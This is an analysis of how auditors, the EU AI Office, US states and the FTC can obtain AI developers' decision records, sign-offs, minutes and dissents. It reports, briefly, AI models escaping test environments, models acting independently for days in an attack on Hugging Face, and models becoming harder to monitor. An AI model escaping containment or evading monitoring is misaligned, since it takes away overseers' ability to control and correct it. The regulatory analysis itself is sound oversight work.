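Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes it as the first such requirement in the United States.

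The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the audit should cover the promises in that framework. But because Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks, an auditor might never examine whether they kept any stronger promises in the voluntary ones.

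Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. Latham & Watkins do not mention minutes or sign-offs by name, but sign-offs should qualify in most cases because the auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. A sample of signed decisions would show whether the people named as decision-makers on the organisation chart actually made the decisions.

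An auditor's access to board minutes is easier to dispute. A developer could argue that the minutes are not "reasonably necessary" because a signed resolution already proves the board's approval. The auditor could reply that without a record of the discussion, nobody can tell whether the board supervised the executives or simply accepted what they proposed. The phrase is broad enough to support either argument.

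A developer may protect its secrets by requiring auditors to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and limit their notes and copies. These restrictions could make it harder for auditors to support a critical finding, especially if the developer disputes what a document said.

In the report, the auditor must explain any material departure from the Act and recommend improvements. The report must also describe the method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether the auditor saw the minutes or relied on interviews. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send redacted copies to state authorities.

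The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Neither company makes nearly as firm a commitment about its own decision records. The auditor's account of a sign-off could therefore outlast the record of the sign-off, and a later investigator would then have to trust that account without being able to check it against the original.

California's SB 813, in the form lawmakers considered in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. A certifier's access to minutes would have depended largely on what it required from applicants. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would have made it easier to complain about auditors, but would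 not have entitled them to see a developer's documents. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California law as of July 2026.

### Security, cost and dependence

Sharing confidential information with more people increases the risk of a leak. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team also works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects and cannot see its work. The concern about leaks is realistic, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information.

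Security is a weaker reason to withhold sign-offs. An approval's date and the approver's name would not help a rival build a model. Minutes and dissents can be more sensitive, since an objection might describe how to get around a filter. A company could redact that detail for a procedural auditor, who needs to know that someone objected and how the company responded but may not need the technique.

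In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some areas unexamined. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice.

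Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified people in Illinois too, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience of formal audits. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, but money alone may not solve the shortage quickly. Procedural work should be easier to staff. An auditor could choose ten decisions at random and ask for the complete file on each, which would take far less time than repeating the tests behind them. The auditor would have to choose the sample because the company would be tempted to offer its best-kept files.

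The companies also choose who reviews them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, although Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. METR acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them for its research. A reviewer who depends on such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

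Anthropic tries to limit conflicts of interest in its rules for reviewing Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also says it should avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Illinois prohibits developers and auditors from having financial interests in each other, and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the following year.

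METR told Anthropic in May 2026 that an important argument was inadequate, and by October METR had more access than any other evaluator, which offers some reassurance. But METR is well funded and has few competitors with comparable expertise. A small commercial auditor who reported that a chief executive had ignored her advisers might find it much harder to get the next contract.

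## What must developers keep for the European Union's AI Office?

Developers that signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice must send the AI Office an unredacted account of why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to go ahead with the model. They keep most of the supporting documents and hand them over only on request. They must also keep track of their "key decisions", but the Code mentions neither minutes nor dissents. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers that don't provide the documents it demands, so it depends less on a company's goodwill than METR or any other invited reviewer does.

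### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as a source of "systemic risk", to test their models, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Neither article specifies how a company should record a decision to release a model.

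Independent experts drafted the Code to supply that kind of detail. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork than other methods. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) cautions that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the law, because the Commission fines companies for infringing the Act. A company that forgot to write a changelog would lose some of its proof of compliance, but might not have infringed the Act.

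In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers systemic risk. In July 2026, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had signed nothing. The Act's duties apply to models released since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

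### The framework and the people responsible

Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework, and to every update, within five business days of approval. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the framework. If a company drops a safeguard, the AI Office should therefore receive the reason.

The five-day deadline also gives companies a reason to record the date of a sign-off, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks don't expressly require. The five days start when a framework is "confirmed", which the Code defines as having received the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so a company needs to be able to show when the last approver agreed to prove that it met the deadline.

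The framework must describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

- Oversight belongs with a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, who doesn't run those businesses, supports and monitors the process.
- An internal audit team or similar body assures the board that the process is adequate.

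A company can choose another arrangement that suits its structure, but a company that follows this pattern is presumed to comply. The measure doesn't require companies to name individuals. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist.

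An official could use this description to check a real decision. Suppose the framework in the imaginary release let only the advisory group set deadlines for new tests. If the company's account of the decision mentioned that the chief executive had changed the deadline from 90 days to 180, the official could see that the chief executive had no authority to do so.

### Reasons in the Model Report

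Under Measure 7.2, a signatory's Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI adopted both requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Model Report must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision and how the company used independent evaluators' findings.

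The last requirement goes further than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require the chief executive's reasons. But a company could probably meet it with a general description. "The chief executive approved the release after considering the advisory group's recommendation" would be true of the imaginary release but would conceal the extra 90 days. Measure 7.2 also doesn't require companies to mention advice from their own staff, only advice from outside.

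The Code is stricter about evidence, and requires companies to include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how they scored each test and drew out the model's abilities. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The imaginary developer would therefore have to report both the 66 per cent score and the 72 per cent score it left out of its system card.

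The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for the Office to approve the report. The company can remove only what national security laws require it to withhold. It can't remove material to protect trade secrets or because it fears leaks, which was Anthropic's stated reason for keeping parts of its Risk Reports from most employees.

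A company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. It can therefore launch the model before submitting the test results, but not before submitting its justification. This is sensible, because a company should not release a model until it has written down why the release is acceptable.

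Decisions about internal use get less attention. A company owes the AI Office a Model Report only when it places a model on the market, so it could use a model internally for months, or cancel its release, without owing one.

### What the company keeps until someone asks

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after they place a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is failing. The assessment must list every instance in which the company didn't follow its framework, with the reasons, and include a plan to prevent any that are likely to recur. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own lapses was this kind of document. The assessment may be the most revealing document a company produces, but the Code doesn't require companies to send it to the AI Office.

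Measure 10.1 lists further information that the AI Office can request, starting with detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into other software, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. The sentence immediately after this list requires companies to keep "documentation" for at least ten years from the model's market launch.

Signatories to the Code must also "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions involved in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and of their justifications for relying on particular methods. They don't have to store this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

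The order of these paragraphs makes it unclear whether companies must keep records of key decisions for ten years. A company could argue that "documentation" means only the four descriptions above the sentence, since the paragraph on decisions uses different words and sets no retention period of its own. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, takes the broader view that signatories must keep detailed records of their risk management for ten years. This reading fits the purpose better, because a company that had deleted its records would struggle to prove its compliance, but the narrower reading follows the layout of the text more closely. The taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs would be a good place to settle the question, since it is supposed to make companies apply the Code consistently.

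A company could record a decision in minutes, but it could also use a signed form or an email. A record of dissent is even less certain than minutes, because a company can record what it decided without recording who disagreed. The Code treats staff's freedom to challenge decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but doesn't require anyone to write the challenges down.

Companies allowed to compile the information later could also be tempted to reconstruct it from memory. A company has kept track of the information if it gathers old emails and approvals when a request arrives, but not if it asks the remaining staff what they think happened. An official who received only a summary could struggle to tell which the company had done, and would need to ask for the dated originals.

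When they wrote the rules on serious incidents, the drafters warned that information about the causes may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, so companies need to track it in advance. The reasons for a release can be lost in the same way. The Code requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later, but it is unclear how long they must keep records of key decisions.

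| Record | How the AI Office gets it | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and changelog | Automatically, within five business days of approval | Not stated |
| Model Report, with reasons for proceeding | Automatically, by market launch; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Not stated |
| Serious incident reports | Automatically; first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | At least five years |
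| Yearly assessment, including breaches of the framework | On request | Not stated |
| Descriptions of architecture, integration, tests and safeguards | On request | At least 10 years after market launch |
| Key decisions | On request | Unclear |
| Minutes and dissents | Not named; on request if they exist and are necessary | Not stated |

### Requests and evaluations

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could request minutes, a sign-off or a dissent if it could explain why it needed them. Each request must include a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and a warning of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading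 answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For fines of this size under the Act, the higher of the two figures applies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office still relies on the company to search its own files. An official who doesn't know about a dissent can ask for "all objections to the release", but can't easily tell whether the answer is complete. Employees who use the AI Office's whistleblower tool could identify a missing document.

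If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and may appoint independent experts to do so. According to the law firm CMS, the draft rules would have let the Commission require access to source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that runs the model. The final rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, also cover confidential information and access to the Commission's file in cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

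An evaluation is a good way to check a disputed test. Experts could repeat the imaginary troubleshooting test and get the 72 per cent score themselves, but they wouldn't learn why the chief executive accepted the risk.

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Since the summer of 2026 it has supervised systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and it can inspect premises and interview people when investigating those systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules for these cases that would let a company see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. The inspection powers are for enforcing the rules on systems, so officials couldn't simply use them to search for a missing sign-off on a model.

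### Can the public read the papers?

Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A historian therefore can't count on the AI Office to preserve a file that the company has thrown away.

Under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can still ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one it received from a company. That right covers a Model Report that the AI Office has obtained, but not minutes that never left the company.

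The Commission can refuse disclosure if it would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, regardless of the public interest. A description of how to get around a biology filter would presumably fall under the security exception.

The EU's courts have let the Commission presume that documents in cartel and merger files are confidential, without examining each one. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the release of a clinical study report that a drug company had submitted to the European Medicines Agency, because the company had not shown specifically how publication would harm it. A Model Report resembles the clinical study report because companies submit both to a regulator as evidence of safety. Once the AI Office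 opened a formal case, the cartel files would be the closer comparison.

A narrow request, such as one for the changelog or the description of how the company decided to proceed, would probably work best, because the Commission must release any part of a document that no exception covers. Companies also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

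### How the AI Office has used its powers

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to offer it access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv had reported them by the 26th (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). One set concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies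 that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply, so a model provider that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

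Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It notes that a request doesn't establish a breach. Arab48 says the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for the questions about training data.

In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic's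 late discovery of a fourth incident, in transcripts its first scan had missed, supports her point, and companies can't report what they haven't found, even when they have a duty to report.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices comes closest to a request for decision records, because a good answer would explain what the company used to believe and why it changed its mind. These accounts do not describe the Commission asking who approved the tests or whether anyone objected.

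Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, such as those about computing use and test results, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. Dated approvals and minutes would be much easier to verify than either.

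### Providers that did not sign

Meta and other providers outside the Code have the same duties under the Act and must show by other adequate means that they fulfil them. The AI Office can send them requests, evaluate their models and fine them. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its provider from the duties on systemic risk.

But these providers haven't committed to deliver a Model Report at launch, to describe how they decided to proceed or to keep track of key decisions. The Act requires technical documentation. According to a note in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the full text, Measure 10.1 covers the extra documentation the Act requires for models with systemic risk. That documentation concerns tests, system architecture and adaptations of the model, while the duties to explain a decision come from the Code.

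A provider without written reasons would still struggle to prove that it had assessed and reduced the risks of its model. It could offer the AI Office a different kind of file from the one the Code describes, but the Office would normally have to ask for it, possibly months after the release.

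## What can American regulators obtain?

State AI laws in the US give officials summaries, incident reports and published frameworks, but none requires a developer to file its recommendations, sign-offs or minutes. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same day. Officials who want the documents behind a decision must demand them under general investigative powers, as California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in autumn 2026.

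### What California receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

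A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so the imaginary developer would probably have met the requirement to publish a report, regardless of what the card left out.

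California's Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Developers send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Californian officials may therefore hear about a model that the EU's AI Office doesn't know about, because developers owe the AI Office a Model Report only when they put a model on the market. California's Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain or require developers to attach the assessment itself.

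Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An incident in which a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would generally qualify only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The report form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not who approved the model's use.

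The Act exempts these incident reports, the internal-use summaries, and reports by protected employees from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year, so a journalist could learn how many there were but not which company had them.

The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the Act, has no express right to the internal-use summaries. The clause that lets officials pass incident and employee reports to other state agencies doesn't mention the summaries. The Act also allows only staff with a specific need to know to see them. The attorney general's lawyers might well meet that test during an investigation, but they would first have to know what to look for.

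### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The original version would have given more access to records. It would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and let the state's attorney general read the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers would also have had to keep the unredacted protocol and their testing records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

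The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive developers' reports in place of the attorney general. The New York State Senate's outline of the Act, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), includes a section on rulemaking authority, so New York may be able to add detail later without new legislation.

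The retention period in the amended law appears to be five years, as in California, but this figure comes from The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, which is weak authority for a legal deadline. It is also uncertain whether New York will receive summaries about internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes all three laws as variations on one template, which suggests that it will. The article doesn't list the summaries among the shared duties, but it also doesn't mention them for Illinois, where developers must submit them.

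According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires developers to publish frameworks from January 2028 and to report critical incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists periodic summaries of internal-use risks and an amendment to the state's Freedom of Information Act that exempts specified information from disclosure. Levi and colleagues give a retention period for the yearly audit report but not for the unredacted framework.

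| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audit report |
| Sent to the state | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours; probably internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
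| Retention of unredacted material | Five years | Reportedly five years | Audit report: life of the model plus five years. Framework: no period reported |
| Who can demand it | No special right in the Act; attorney general by subpoena | The attorney general's express access was in the original version | The auditor; attorney general when investigating a breach |
| Protection from public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports | At least the state's general exemptions for trade secrets and safety | Specified information |

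### Redacted passages and missing reasons

California lets a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't specify when the five years begin.

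The duty to keep unredacted information covers only what a developer removes from a document it publishes. If the company in the imaginary release had blacked out a paragraph in the system card about a weakness in the biology filter, it would have to keep the paragraph and tell readers that it had removed something. But the 72 per cent score, the biologist's objection and the chief executive's change to the deadline were never in the card, so this rule doesn't require the company to keep any of them.

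A cautious lawyer has a reason to leave an awkward fact out of the draft rather than redact it, because redacting it alerts readers and creates a file that the company must keep for five years.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a company misled the public by publishing only the lower of two scores. But to prove it, the attorney general would need the evidence report that contains the higher score, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep that report.

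Earlier proposals would have preserved somewhat more. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to keep the unredacted protocol, with records and dates of every revision. Those dates could help settle disputes over when a company changed its rules. New York's original rule on testing records would probably have required the company to keep the 72 per cent score. Neither provision would clearly have covered the biologist's objection, which was an opinion about the results.

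SB 53 gives California an indirect way to require written reasons. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so the state can enforce any promise in it to write something down. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so the state can enforce the promise of a written justification in that document. If OpenAI approved a covered model without one, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

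OpenAI's promise to record its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning is harder to enforce this way, because it appears in the separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has two separate documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes that framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic's promise to document its findings on suspected breaches appears only in the scaling policy, California probably can't penalise the company just for breaking it.

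### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). Those safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

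OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied with the law. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, said the company had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. A reader could think the framework required these safeguards for internal use of any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

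This makes some sense, because a model that can break into a computer but soon loses track of its plan is less likely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. But OpenAI didn't claim to have met the stricter standard in substance. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the clause applied.

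Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks done in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage cyberattacks. But OpenAI credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the company's own network exercises, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

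OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet treated long-range autonomy as absent although it had no good way to measure it. It may have had a reason for this difference, but the system card doesn't give one.

Critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company promises, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

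### Did OpenAI's interpretation come before its decision?

OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card when it released the model, so the interpretation wasn't invented in reply to the Midas Project. But the card doesn't show whether the people who approved the model had read the clause this way. They may have concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary and recorded why. Or someone drafting the card may have noticed the problem and chosen the interpretation that fitted what the company had already done.

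The best evidence would be the Safety Advisory Group's decision on GPT-5.3-Codex and the reasoning OpenAI has promised to document, provided the decision is dated. A sentence written before approval, such as "internal safeguards are not required because the model lacks long-range autonomy", would support OpenAI's account. A finding about autonomy alone would not support it, because the group could have studied autonomy for another purpose without considering the clause.

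The relevant date may be the start of internal use rather than the public release. The disputed safeguards concern large-scale use inside the company, and employees would ordinarily use a coding model before customers do. If OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex heavily in January, a memo from 4 February would show that the interpretation came before the launch, but not that anyone had applied it when internal use began. An investigator would also need the approval for internal use, if one exists.

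Drafts of the April 2025 framework could show what its writers originally meant. A comment on a draft explaining that the safeguards were only for models with both abilities would make OpenAI's claim about the intended meaning much stronger. The internal Safeguards Report on GPT-5.3-Codex might also help. The summary OpenAI published in the system card leaves out details that could help attackers, and it doesn't show when the company first discussed the clause.

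SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A record dated before the release would help OpenAI with that defence. The Act has no similar exception for failing to comply with a framework, so a court would still have to decide what the clause required.

It would also have to decide which document the law made binding. The Midas Project assumed it was the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May, and by July Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

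California had announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex by mid-November 2026. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public can't tell whether officials examined the allegation and dismissed it or never opened a case.

The July attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models in the attack had reportedly operated independently for days. If so, OpenAI's narrower interpretation would seem to require the safeguards for those models. The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same five months earlier.

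On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The lawsuit is not a ruling on the February allegation. To prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", the state will want internal records of what its staff believed before the tests.

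### How a subpoena reaches unfiled papers

Bonta had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, and OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. Such a subpoena isn't limited to the documents listed in SB 53. The state can ask for a sign-off or a dissent if it is relevant to a possible violation of California law, even though no AI statute requires the company to file either.

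The FTC works in a similar way at the federal level. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and before deciding whether to sue, it can send a company a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

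Regulators can use consumer law to obtain decision records because a claim may be deceptive in light of what the company knew. If the imaginary developer had advertised that its model was "below the danger threshold on every test", the FTC could ask for the evidence report and find the 72 per cent score. It could also ask whether the chief executive knew about the score when she approved the advertisement. OpenAI said publicly that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its "full testing and governance process". To check this, an agency would need the records of that process. The FTC has not said it is examining the statement.

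The FTC's 2026 investigation began in the summer and became public on 30 September, when Axios published Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). Two weeks later, on 14 October, the agency sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop: The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, described their contents from a single unnamed source:

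- Each demand is more than 50 pages long.
- The FTC wants documents about security incidents and the companies' safeguarding practices.
- It also wants marketing materials and documents that detail the companies' privacy policies.
- It plans to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to compel top executives to testify about their products.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and their focus on possible consumer protection violations, but declined to comment further. The FTC has not published the demands, so it is unclear whether they cover sign-offs, board minutes or the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. "Safeguarding practices" could include a recommendation to strengthen a filter, or only the written policy on filters.

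The FTC might start with the kind of material it requested from OpenAI in 2023. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency asked for OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about what its products could do, its disclosures about their limitations and risks, and any research into how consumers understood them. Investigators could then pick out a safety claim from that material and ask for the internal papers behind it.

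The planned demands to outside organisations could be especially useful. If they go to evaluators such as METR, the FTC might obtain copies of documents or correspondence that the developer no longer has. Testimony could also fill gaps in the written record. An investigator could ask the imaginary chief executive under oath why she extended the deadline, although her answer would depend on her memory and might be hard to check. CBS News wrote that executives might have to testify before Congress, but an FTC demand compels testimony for the agency's own investigation.

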